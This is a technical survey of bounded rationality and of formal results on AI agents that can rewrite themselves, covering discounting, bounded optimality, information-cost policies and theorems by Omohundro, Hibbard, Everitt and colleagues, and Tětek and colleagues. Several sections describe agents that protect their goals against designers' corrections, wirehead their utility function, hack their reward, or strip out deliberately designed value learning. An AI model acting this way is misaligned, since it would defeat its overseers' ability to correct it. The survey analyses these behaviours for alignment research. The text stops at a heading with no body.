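# Boundedly rational agents and long-horizon alignment guarantees

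## Ideal utility maximisers and the ways real agents fall short

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and a utility maximiser is an agent whose choices serve a single numerical measure of how good things are. Many formal results on AI safety are theorems about whether a utility maximiser would keep its goals when it could change them, let people switch it off, or gather power. The theorems usually assume a perfect maximiser, which works out everything its beliefs imply and always takes the best action. No physical machine or animal does that. The economist Herbert Simon began the field of bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited time, memory, knowledge or accuracy.

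In this literature, an agent is aligned if its behaviour serves what its designers want. Designers would like a proof that the agent will stay aligned over a very long run. A proof about a perfect maximiser helps them only if part of it still holds when the agent makes mistakes. Checking this requires an exact description of the ideal agent and of each way an agent can fall short of it.

### The ideal agent

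*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses a standard model. At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation from another finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy assigns a next action to every possible history. For every history and action, a belief assigns a probability to each possible next observation.

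A utility function u represents what the agent cares about by assigning each step a number between 0 and 1. The number can depend on the whole history, not only the latest observation, so an agent can care about having kept a promise as well as about its present state. Using the range from 0 to 1 loses little generality, since any utility function with fixed upper and lower limits can be rescaled to fit it.

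The agent weights each further step into the future by another factor of γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy at a given history is then the expected discounted sum of utility from that point on:

V = E[ u(this step) + γ·u(next step) + γ²·u(the step after) + … ]

The expectation is over the observations the agent believes possible, with actions chosen by the policy. To compare single actions, theorists define Q(h, a) as the expected immediate utility of taking action a after history h, plus γ times the expected value of what follows. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value at any history. The ideal agent follows an optimal policy.

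Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfect rationality doesn't require omniscience, because an ideal agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs. But exact maximisation takes a great deal of computation. With ten actions and ten observations, there are 100 possible continuations after one step and 10²⁰ after ten, and the agent has to consider all of them before it acts. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent of this type, is not even computable.

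### What the discount factor does

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ gets the full utility of 1 at every step forever. Its value is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying by γ removes the first term, so γS = S − 1 and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can achieve a higher value. Tětek and colleagues note that losses under different discount factors are not comparable until one divides them by this maximum. For example, a loss of 1 is a tenth of the maximum when γ = 0.9 and a hundredth when γ = 0.99.

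A second useful number is the half-life, the number of steps k after which the weight falls to one half. Setting γᵏ = ½ gives k = −1/log₂γ, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards from the first half-life make up half of the largest attainable value.

| Discount factor γ | Largest value 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life in steps | Steps that contain 99% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
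| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99, and so a half-life of about 69 steps, can either collect 0.5 at every step forever, which is worth 50, or build something that yields nothing until it is finished and 1 at every step afterwards. If building takes 68 steps, the project is worth 100 × 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5, and the agent builds. If it takes 69 steps, the project is worth 49.98 and the agent takes the steady reward. With γ = 0.9, the steady reward is worth 5 and the 69-step project is worth less than 0.01.

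Tětek and colleagues give three reasons for discounting the future: technical limits on planning, growing uncertainty about the future, and the difficulty of comparing futures whose undiscounted totals are all infinite. They use exponential discounting because it is the only scheme that doesn't depend on the date and keeps the agent's preferences consistent. The agent always gives a step γ¹⁰ times the weight of the step ten before it, no matter when it makes the comparison. They acknowledge that discounting conflicts with caring about the long term for its own sake.

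Value is recalculated from each history, with discounting starting again at the current step. When γ = 0.99, rewards after step 459 make up about 1% of the total attainable from the first step, but all of the total attainable from step 459 onward. A loss that is negligible when measured from the start can therefore be enormous for the people who live with the agent later. Nearly optimal agents that can rewrite themselves may deteriorate for this reason.

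### Good enough, and as good as the machine allows

Simon's own proposal was satisficing. The agent fixes an aspiration level L, examines options one after another, and takes the first whose value is at least L. Suppose the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With L = 0.9, the agent examines ten options on average and accepts one worth 0.95 on average. With L = 0.99, those averages rise to a hundred options and a value of 0.995. If each look reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005, the best level is L = 0.9. Raising it to 0.99 would gain 0.045 in value but lose 0.45 to the 90 extra looks.

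Calculations like this one need a search problem simple enough to solve on paper. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with descriptive value but object that it led to no general method for designing agents. In their view, a designer could tune the aspiration level for certain problems, but the structure of the agent stayed fixed.

Their alternative is bounded optimality, and it moves the optimisation from actions to programs. Take a machine M, the set of all programs that M can run, and a task environment, meaning a set of environments with probabilities attached and a utility function over what happens in them. Write V(l, M, E) for the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. The perfectly rational agent maximises V over every conceivable mapping from observation histories to actions. The bounded-optimal agent runs

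l_opt = the program l, among those M can run, with the largest V(l, M, E).

Russell and Subramanian call a mapping feasible if it produces its output at the right moment, and a computable mapping can fail to do so. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searches the game tree to the end would find the right move, but by their figure it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and run out of time. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected score. A program with that score is l_opt by definition, though nobody knows which one it is.

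An older idea, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, was that an agent should account for the time and effort that thinking takes within each decision. But working out how long to think also takes time, often more than solving the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by moving the hard optimisation problem to the designer, who must solve it beforehand.

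Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program for a simple class of agents. For example, an agent might have three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. It runs rules in sequence and uses the best answer it has at the deadline. If the deadline is known to be at 8 seconds, the best program is the 7-second rule alone. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, that program is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence does better. An agent that could run all the rules instantly would score 0.7. The machine and the rules are the same throughout, so a bounded agent's best program depends on its task environment in a way that an ideal agent's does not.

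Russell and Subramanian expect exact bounded optimality to be hard to reach in larger spaces of programs, so they define an asymptotic version. As in the theory of algorithms, this version ignores constant factors in speed, so a program can qualify even if it needs faster hardware to match its rivals. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let a program's worst-case performance at n be its performance in its worst environment of that complexity. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every n above n₀, l's worst-case performance on a machine k times faster is at least as good as that of any rival program on the original machine.

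Russell and Subramanian prove that, under this relaxation, one program can compete with the best program for each pattern of deadlines without having been designed for any one of them. The program is built from solutions for deadlines that double in length. In the three-rule example, on a machine four times faster, a program that runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule has at every moment an answer at least as good as the best program for the random deadline has on the slow machine.

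Limits on agents can improve outcomes. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman on the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Unbounded players who know the number of rounds always betray each other in equilibrium. If each player is instead a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

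### Putting a ceiling on the error

Bounded optimality is tied to a machine, and for most machines of interest nobody can compute l_opt or its value. Tětek and colleagues leave the machine out altogether and put a ceiling on how wrong the agent can be. They treat four kinds of error separately:

- An ε-optimiser takes, at a stated history h, an action whose Q(h, a) is at most ε below the best attainable there.
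- An agent with utility error ε has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most ε at any step of any history.
- An agent with belief error ε gives every set of possible next observations a probability within ε of the correct one.
- An impatient agent has a discount factor γ smaller than the correct one.

The ceilings are in different units. The ε of an ε-optimiser is an amount of total discounted value, so it should be compared with 1/(1 − γ). The ε of a utility error applies at every step and can accumulate. Belief error also has a relative version, which requires the ratio of the agent's probability to the correct one to lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The relative version matters for rare events. An agent that assigns a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 has an absolute error of only 0.0009, but it is off by a factor of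 ten.

This approach is appealing because it is general. A theorem about ε-optimisers covers every agent that meets the ceiling, however it works internally. That includes agents whose errors all fall where they do the most harm, and real errors may be less harmful. Tětek and colleagues call their model very simple and suspect that a range of more natural models would show a similar dependence on time and error size. But they also say the analysis would differ significantly for models with random errors, and they name the information-cost model as one worth studying.

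### Paying to depart from a habit

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, start from an agent that already has a default policy π₀, something like a habit. It can do better than the habit by deliberating, but deliberation costs something, and they measure the cost by how far the new policy π moves from the old one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

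D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log[ π(a)/π₀(a) ],

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on actions that π₀ made unlikely. The agent chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a)·U(a) − (1/β) · D(π‖π₀),

where U(a) is the value of action a and β sets the price of information: the larger β is, the cheaper it is to deliberate. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives an equivalent picture, in which the agent maximises expected reward but can afford to move only a fixed number of bits away from its default.

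Calculus gives the answer. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, with the probabilities held to a total of 1, leaves U(a) − (1/β)·log[π(a)/π₀(a)] equal to the same constant for every action. Hence

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(β·U(a)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the default is uniform, this is the Boltzmann policy, also known as softmax or logit choice, and physicists' usage gives β its name, inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent just follows its habit. As β grows without limit it becomes the perfect maximiser. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) presents the model as a generalisation of logit choice to any default policy.

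Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9, the default is uniform and β = 10. The odds on the better action are exp(10 × 0.1) = e, about 2.72 to 1, so the agent takes it about 73% of the time. Its expected value is 0.973 and the information penalty is 0.011, for a net 0.962. Always taking the better action would yield 1 minus a penalty of 0.069, a net 0.931, and keeping the uniform default would net 0.95. The randomness is therefore part of the optimal plan under this penalty, rather than an error in carrying it out. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) notes that this separates the model from approaches that treat random choice as an approximation to perfect rationality.

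The agent's habitual default strongly affects what it chooses. If the default puts 90% on the worse action, the agent with β = 10 takes the better one only 23% of the time. The number of options also has a large effect. With the same β and a uniform default over one action worth 1 and ninety-nine worth 0.9, the agent takes the best action less than 3% of the time.

An agent can produce such a policy without any calculus. It draws an action at random from its default and accepts it with probability exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how far the action's value lies below the best. If it rejects the action, it draws again. A higher β makes the agent search longer. With a hundred options, it takes 2.7 draws on average at β = 10 and almost a hundred at β = 100, where it finds the best action more than 99% of the time.

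The model also connects to the ceilings of Tětek and colleagues. The agent can always choose the best action a* with certainty, at an information cost of (1/β)·log(1/π₀(a*)), so its expected loss on a single choice is at most that amount. In the two-action example, this bound is 0.069 and the true loss is 0.027. Over one choice, the information-cost agent is therefore an ε-optimiser on average, with an ε that shrinks as β rises and grows as the default probability of a* falls.

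*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends KL divergence as a stand-in for any computing resource, on the ground that the use of every resource must increase with the amount of information processed. This argument supports the claim that resource use rises with KL divergence, but it doesn't establish by how much, and Ortega and Braun left the link to running time and memory for future work. Working out what a given processor will do in a second still requires Russell and Subramanian's framework.

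Other measures can replace KL as the cost. KL has the drawback of becoming infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that its default rules out. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) instead proposes a distance that depends on how far probability has to move between actions. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) extends the model to a family of divergences. Under one of these, the Pearson χ² divergence, the two-action agent with β = 10 takes the better action 62.5% of the time, compared with 73% under KL. The exponential form of the Boltzmann policy comes from the KL cost, so a theorem that relies on that form may not hold for a different cost.

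### The Path Divergence Objective

The formulas above cover a single choice by an agent that can see its situation. Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), extends the idea to sequences of choices in environments whose true state the agent can't observe directly. He calls the result the Path Divergence Objective, where "divergence" means KL divergence. Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues had presented it earlier at a workshop, in *Path Divergence Objective*.

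The agent has a model Q of how entire histories will unfold, including the hidden states and its own actions, and a default model Q₀ from before it did any thinking. It chooses Q, and its policy with it, to maximise

E[U(h)] − (1/β) · D(Q‖Q₀),

where h is a complete history up to some final step. Hyland then turns utilities into probabilities, with a "preference model" P that gives each history a probability proportional to exp(β·U(h)). Maximising the expression above is equivalent to minimising D(Q‖P) − E[log Q₀(h)], and this is the Path Divergence Objective: the agent brings what it predicts close to what it would like to see, without straying too far from its habits.

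If the agent's preferences concern only its observations and actions, the first term splits into three parts. The first rewards observations that reduce uncertainty about the hidden state. The second compares expected observations with preferred ones. The third measures how far the agent's actual behaviour differs from the behaviour it would prefer, which Hyland calls the intention–behaviour gap. On this account, curiosity needs no separate bonus because it follows from the same trade-off.

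Hyland tests the objective on a small maze. One arm contains a reward of 1 and another a punishment of 4. The agent doesn't know which is which, but a cue in a third arm reveals it and deducts a fee from the agent's reward. The agent can visit two places. Entering one of the first two arms without the cue yields −1.5 on average, while seeing the cue first and then collecting the reward yields 1 minus the fee. A perfect maximiser therefore visits the cue whenever the fee is below 1 and otherwise stays put. Agents with low β earn less than the maximiser, but they approach it as β rises, and their average reward varies smoothly with the fee. Agents built on expected free energy, a rival objective from neuroscience, switch behaviour abruptly, and they do so at fees where switching is a mistake.

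The thesis therefore adds planning over time and hidden states to Ortega and Braun's model, and lets the objective penalise changes in the agent's picture of the world as well as in its policy. The maze tests only part of this, because it holds the picture of the world fixed. The penalty then reduces to a KL term on the policy at each step, so the agent is Ortega and Braun's, extended to sequences of decisions. Hyland notes that the model omits the resources needed to learn the world model and draw inferences from it, as well as errors in carrying out a plan. His algorithm for finding the best policy takes time exponential in the number of steps, and the objective covers a fixed, finite run. The model describes bounded agents in more detail than an ε does, but the thesis has no theorem about whether they keep serving anyone's goals in the long run.

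### What can grow

A theorem about long-run alignment concerns the gap between the best attainable value of the designers' utility function and the value the agent achieves by that same function. A divergence result is a proof that this gap grows, either without limit or up to its maximum, as some other quantity increases. A long-horizon guarantee is a proved limit on the gap over a very long or indefinitely long run. The increasing quantity in a divergence result can be any of three, and confusing them makes results seem to contradict each other.

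Time is the obvious one. The same agent runs on and its behaviour gets worse, as can happen when near-optimal agents rewrite themselves.

Optimisation power is how strongly an agent concentrates outcomes on those its utility function ranks highest, and β is one measure of it. In a variant of the earlier example with a hundred options, the option the agent rates at 1 is worthless to the designers, who agree with its ratings of the other ninety-nine. At β = 10 the agent seldom chooses the bad option, and the designers lose 0.024 on average. At β = 100 it nearly always chooses it, and they lose 0.896, almost the most they could lose. The loss grows because the agent optimises its utility function more strongly, not because more time has passed.

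Even when the agent's utility function is correct and β stays at 10, expected loss grows with the number of options. It is 0.027 with two options and 0.097 with a hundred, and it approaches its maximum of 0.1 as the number increases further. More optimisation power would help here, whereas it caused the harm when the utility function was faulty. In Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic definition, the environment's complexity n likewise grows, and the program may run on a faster machine to compensate.

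Results also differ in which cases they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, while an average-case guarantee holds in expectation over a probability distribution of environments or errors. Russell and Subramanian define their asymptotic standard both ways. Tětek and colleagues work mainly with the worst case because they want to know whether formal guarantees are available for powerful autonomous systems. They concede that this may be too pessimistic, and that their results don't imply that every such agent will perform as badly as the bounds allow. A worst-case divergence result shows that some agent within the assumptions goes wrong, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often this happens. An average doesn't show how losses are distributed. With γ = 0.99, an average loss of 1 out of 100 might mean a small shortfall on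 every run or the loss of everything on one run in a hundred.

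## Perfectly rational agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can act on the physical world can in principle act on itself, for instance by connecting to a terminal and editing its own code. A proof that its current policy serves its designers therefore holds only until the first edit. Self-editing does no harm if the agent is a perfect maximiser and evaluates its edits in a particular way. This result began as an informal argument.

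### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. One is to preserve their goals. His recurring example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines somebody trying to add checkers to that function. The robot resists because it judges the change by its current utility function, and a future with checkers would contain less chess.

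In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) doubted that designers could just forbid self-modification. If a rewrite would serve the agent's goals, the agent will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. An agent with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code might build a second agent to run the edited version. It is safer if the agent can rewrite itself but does not want to do so harmfully.

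The same lecture lists three cases in which a rational agent would change its utility function after all. The first is a goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the time during which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The second is a shortage of memory so severe that the agent gains by deleting unused parts of the function. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is commitment. Suppose the chess robot expects a total value of 60, and a thief will take hardware worth 20 of it unless he is sure that the robot would retaliate. Retaliating wins no games, so a robot with its original goal wouldn't do it, and the thief knows this. If the robot visibly changes its utility function to value retaliation, it deters the theft and keeps all 60.

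### An optimal policy that never changes itself

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) states the argument as a proposition. In its model, a policy returns an action and the policy to use next (its successor) after each history. The policy's value is the usual discounted sum, with the successor making the later choices. Let π* be the policy that always picks the pair with the highest value, and suppose that it keeps itself whenever doing so ties for best. Then π* always picks itself as its successor.

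The proof is by contradiction. If some other successor π′ were strictly better after some history, it would have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. Both policies receive the same utility at that point, so the pair π′ chooses next would have to be worth more than the pair π* chooses. This is impossible because π* by definition chooses the pair worth most.

The result depends heavily on the tie rule. Hibbard found the rule reasonable, since a rewrite that gains nothing is hardly worth the effort. But he proved only that one optimal policy never modifies itself, and an agent might follow a different optimal policy that breaks ties differently.

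The Gödel machine follows the same rule of changing only for a strict gain. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what it knows about the environment. It rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. A Gödel machine whose goal is to win at chess could therefore replace that goal only after proving that the change would help it win at chess. But it has to pass up every improvement that it can't prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic leave some truths unprovable,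 and a machine with limited time also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, wanted a stronger result than Hibbard's, because a designer who cares about safety needs to know that every optimal policy is safe, however it breaks ties.

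In the model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other names the policy that the agent will use at the next step. In a second version, the agent instead names a utility function and then follows a policy that is optimal for it. An agent that names its current policy or utility function again does not modify itself. The model uses names because policies are functions of histories and histories here contain policies, so if an action could pick out any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Computer programs are the natural choice of names, but some policies cannot be written as programs.

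The two versions are closely related. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in a setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 when it doesn't. So an agent that can choose its next utility function can also bring about any change in its behaviour. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy already specifies what to do after learning something.

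The model lets the agent make any nameable modification at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do, because if an agent with unlimited opportunity refrains from harmful rewrites, one with fewer opportunities will too.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that beliefs and utility functions are modification-independent, meaning that they depend on the worldly parts of past actions and on the observations, but not on the record of rewrites. The utility function therefore contains no penalty for self-modification, and the agent has to avoid bad rewrites because of their consequences. The condition on beliefs, which they call mainly technical, means that a rewrite does not itself affect the world. Together, these conditions rule out all three of Omohundro's exceptions. A goal about one's own goal makes utility depend on the record of rewrites, freed memory is an effect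 of the rewrite on the world, and the thief in the commitment example reacts to what he can see of the robot's utility function. Hibbard's proposition similarly requires that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Neither result covers an agent whose code others can inspect, and such an agent can benefit from changing its goal.

### Three ways of judging a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function, u₁, is the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can submit a certain string that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

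Whether it does so depends on how it calculates value. Let e be the observation that follows history h and action a. Write u and π for the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ for the ones that a installs. The three agents that Everitt and colleagues define differ in where the primes go:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(hae) + γ·V^π(hae) ]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ·V^π(hae) ]
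- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ·V^π′(hae) ]

The V terms apply the same rule to later steps. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents judge the whole future by the utility function they have now. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while the realistic agent expects its successor to choose them.

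Suppose γ = 0.99, the agent's best chess earns 0.6 per step on average, and the agent can make a good move and rewrite itself in the same step. Suppose also that a successor content with anything would submit illegal moves and earn nothing.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves from | Value of playing on | Value of switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy | 60 | 100 |
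| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its successor | 60 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent's choice is an instance of Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 14, which has a one-line proof. A policy that always installs the utility function "always 1" gets 1 at every future step, as judged by that function, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value. The agent therefore strictly gains by rewriting itself unless it could already count on full utility forever. The hedonistic agent in the formula above also fails to foresee its successor's moves, but Everitt and colleagues note that a version with that foresight would rewrite itself too. The incentive comes from judging the future by a future utility function, and they see it in agents built, as in reinforcement learning, to optimise the utility of each moment as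 it comes. After the rewrite the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst scenario it cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility and could be hard to stop, while in a milder one it doesn't mind being shut down.

Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. Take two policies that are identical except that they name different successors after one particular history. The ignorant formula calculates the future from the present policy in both cases. If the belief, the utility function and all the nameable policies do not depend on the record of rewrites, the two policies have the same value. The agent is therefore indifferent between them and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

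They also observe that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents. An indifferent agent that breaks ties by keeping its current policy will never modify itself. So the existence of a non-modifying optimal policy doesn't show whether an agent understands rewrites or just happens to leave itself alone.

### Why the realistic agent's successors stay optimal

A realistic agent scores well by u₁ almost by definition, as Everitt and colleagues say themselves, because expected u₁-utility is what its formula calculates. Their Theorem 16 adds something about its successors. Suppose the initial policy π₁ is optimal under the realistic formula. Then at every step t, and for every sequence of observations,

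Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the realistic value judged by u₁, π_t is whatever policy the agent has by then, and h is the history that its own choices have produced. The current version always does exactly as well as the original would have done in its place.

The proof first shows that a perfect agent can't do better by rewriting itself. Any chain of successors makes a definite move after each sequence of observations. A single policy that never modifies itself can make the same moves, because a policy may depend on the entire history. So the best attainable value is the same with or without rewriting, and it doesn't depend on which rewrites the agent has already made.

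The rest is an induction over time:

1. At the first step, π₁ picks a best action, by assumption.
2. Suppose that π_t picks a best action at history h, and that this action names π_{t+1} as successor. Suppose also that π_{t+1} would act suboptimally after some next observation e′.
3. Compare the same move with π₁ named as successor instead. It does at least as well after every observation and strictly better after e′. Since e′ has positive probability, its expected value is strictly higher.
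4. So π_t had a better action available, which contradicts step 2. Hence π_{t+1} picks a best action after every observation, and the argument repeats from there.

A policy that plays well today and names a bad successor tomorrow doesn't escape, because the value of its action includes everything that follows.

Steps 1 and 4 depend on perfect optimality. Suppose a chess program plays perfectly except after one reply by the opponent, which the agent expects with probability one in a million. The program's mistake after that reply lowers the value by 2. Naming this program as successor therefore lowers the agent's present value by 0.99 × 2/1,000,000, or about 0.000002. A perfect maximiser has an option that is better by that amount, and takes it. If the agent only has to come within ε of the best value, a loss smaller than ε is consistent with that requirement, which is how nearly optimal agents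 can deteriorate.

The theorem allows rewrites that change nothing of value. For example, the chess agent may replace its program with one that picks the same moves faster. This is one reason Everitt and colleagues prefer not to penalize self-modification in the utility function. But their model doesn't account for the computation the agent uses, so the agent has no reason to prefer the faster program. Schmidhuber's utility function does include computation time.

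Theorem 16 also applies only to histories that the agent can reach through its own choices. If the chess agent always opens with the queen's pawn, it may adopt a successor that would play terribly after opening with the king's pawn. This bad play never occurs, though, because the theorem covers every reply the opponent could make to the moves the agent does choose.

### "Surely" or "almost surely"

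Tětek and colleagues recover Theorem 16 as the zero-error case of their own result. With no error, the action that π₁ would take is never worth less than the action that π_t takes, and on average it is worth no more. The two actions must therefore be worth the same, except perhaps on a set of histories with probability zero. Tětek and colleagues therefore state the theorem as holding "almost surely". They say that a counterexample to the original, unqualified version is easy to find, but they don't give one.

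Under the assumptions that both papers state, "almost surely" doesn't seem to exclude any finite history. Both papers require the belief to give every observation a positive probability after any history and action, and the agent's own actions involve no chance. The probability of a finite history is therefore a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. For example, if no observation ever has a probability below 0.001, a given run of 20 observations has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶⁰. An endless sequence of observations can have probability zero, but the equation in Theorem 16 only concerns the history up to some step t.

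The distinction matters when an agent's belief rules something out. Suppose the chess agent gives probability zero to the opponent's opening with an edge pawn. It can name a successor that types gibberish after that opening without changing its expected value. The theorem then fails on a history the agent considers impossible, even though the opponent could still play the move. Tětek and colleagues use a belief with a zero-probability observation in another of their constructions, so they may have had such cases in mind. Step 3 of the induction fails for these beliefs. Everitt and colleagues can leave out the "almost" because they assume positive probabilities.

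### A protected goal can be the wrong one

Theorem 16 protects u₁ even if u₁ is a bad utility function. The chess agent's u₁ is the reward it receives, so hacking the chessboard program to always give a reward of 1 would have a utility of 100, compared with 60 for honest play. The hack changes the agent's observations but not its utility function, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations, and supports this with two worked examples but no general proof.

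Designers who notice a mistake in u₁ will want to correct it, and Everitt and colleagues write that the realistic agent will resist. The ability to accept such corrections is called corrigibility, and it has its own formal literature. Everitt and colleagues' prediction goes a little beyond their theorem. In their model only the agent can change its utility function, so the theorem shows only that the agent won't adopt a correction that leads it to act worse by u₁. The claim that it would also stop other people from making the correction again relies on Omohundro's argument, and proving it would require a model in which the environment can alter the agent.

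Because the realistic agent judges future outcomes by u₁, it can also undo features that its designers put in on purpose. If it is designed to learn its values by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, it prefers a successor that has stopped learning them. If its designers make it occasionally try unpromising actions so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs about the world, it may remove those trials because they usually lower expected utility.

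Finally, the model assumes the agent knows exactly which actions rewrite it and what they turn it into. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A rover that doesn't know what a rock will do to its computer can rewrite itself by accident, just as the ignorant agent can, however carefully it evaluates the rewrites it recognises.

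## Nearly optimal agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues proved that the successors of a perfect maximiser do as well as the original would have done. For an agent that is only nearly optimal, Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues gives an upper bound on how much worse its successors can do on average.

### Theorem 7

The agent again chooses a worldly action and a successor at every step, and its beliefs and utility function ignore the record of rewrites. Suppose that its first policy π₁ is an ε-optimiser at the empty history, before anything has happened. Let π_t be the policy in charge at step t and h the history up to then. Then for every t,

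E[ Q(h, π_t(h)) ] ≥ E[ Q(h, π₁(h)) ] − min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ).

The left side is the value the agent achieves from step t on. The first term on the right is the value it would achieve if its policy were reset to π₁ at that step. Both are averages over the histories that the agent's own choices produce, using the probabilities the agent assigns to observations.

To prove this, we compare the agent with an alternative that makes the same moves up to step t − 1 and then restores π₁. Let δ be the alternative's average gain in value over the agent from step t on. Discounted to the first step, this gain is γ^(t−1)·δ. The value of π₁ at the first step includes everything its successors will do, and no alternative can exceed it by more than ε. So γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, which means δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The other limit holds because no agent can lose more than the largest attainable value, 1/(1−γ).

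The bound doubles with every half-life. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and it reaches the maximum of 100 after about 917 steps. Improving accuracy by making ε a thousand times smaller delays the maximum by only 687 steps.

Designers who care only about value discounted from the first step lose at most ε, so Tětek and colleagues say they need not worry. The theorem matters to designers who care about later steps for their own sake.

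### A chain of policies that reaches the bound

An upper bound might be far above anything that can happen. Tětek and colleagues show that this one isn't, using an environment with a single observation and two actions, 0 and 1. Action 1 yields a utility of 1 and action 0 yields nothing. There is an endless list of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and each π_i always names π_{i+1} as its successor. Policy π_i takes action 1 if i is at most

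b = ln((1−γ)·ε) / ln γ + 1

and action 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, b is about 917.4. The agent therefore takes the good action for 917 steps and the bad one forever after. At the first step, the loss is 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or 0.0099, so π₁ is an ε-optimiser.

| Step t | Bound at step t | Value lost from step t on | The same loss as weighted at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
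| 101 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.0099 |
| 501 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 0.0099 |
| 701 | 11.36 | 11.29 | 0.0099 |
| 918 | 100 | 100 | 0.0099 |

The last column never changes because every row measures the same future loss, each time from a step nearer to it. In this example only the agent's prospects deteriorate, although Tětek and colleagues describe its performance as deteriorating exponentially. Its behaviour is perfect for 917 steps, so somebody watching its score would notice nothing until the score fell to zero. A slow decline can also fit within the same ε. If the agent gives up 0.00005 of utility at the first step and that loss grows by 0.5% with each step, it is still an ε-optimiser at the start, but it earns nothing from about step 1,985 on.

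Tětek and colleagues say that the bound is tight up to a factor of γ, which is 0.99 here. This is accurate for the loss shown in the table, which is measured against the best attainable value. Theorem 7 instead compares π_t with a restored π₁, which would start the same countdown again and so also lose 0.0099. The difference matters only early on. At step 918, restoring π₁ would recover 99.99 of the 100.

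### A disaster after one rare observation

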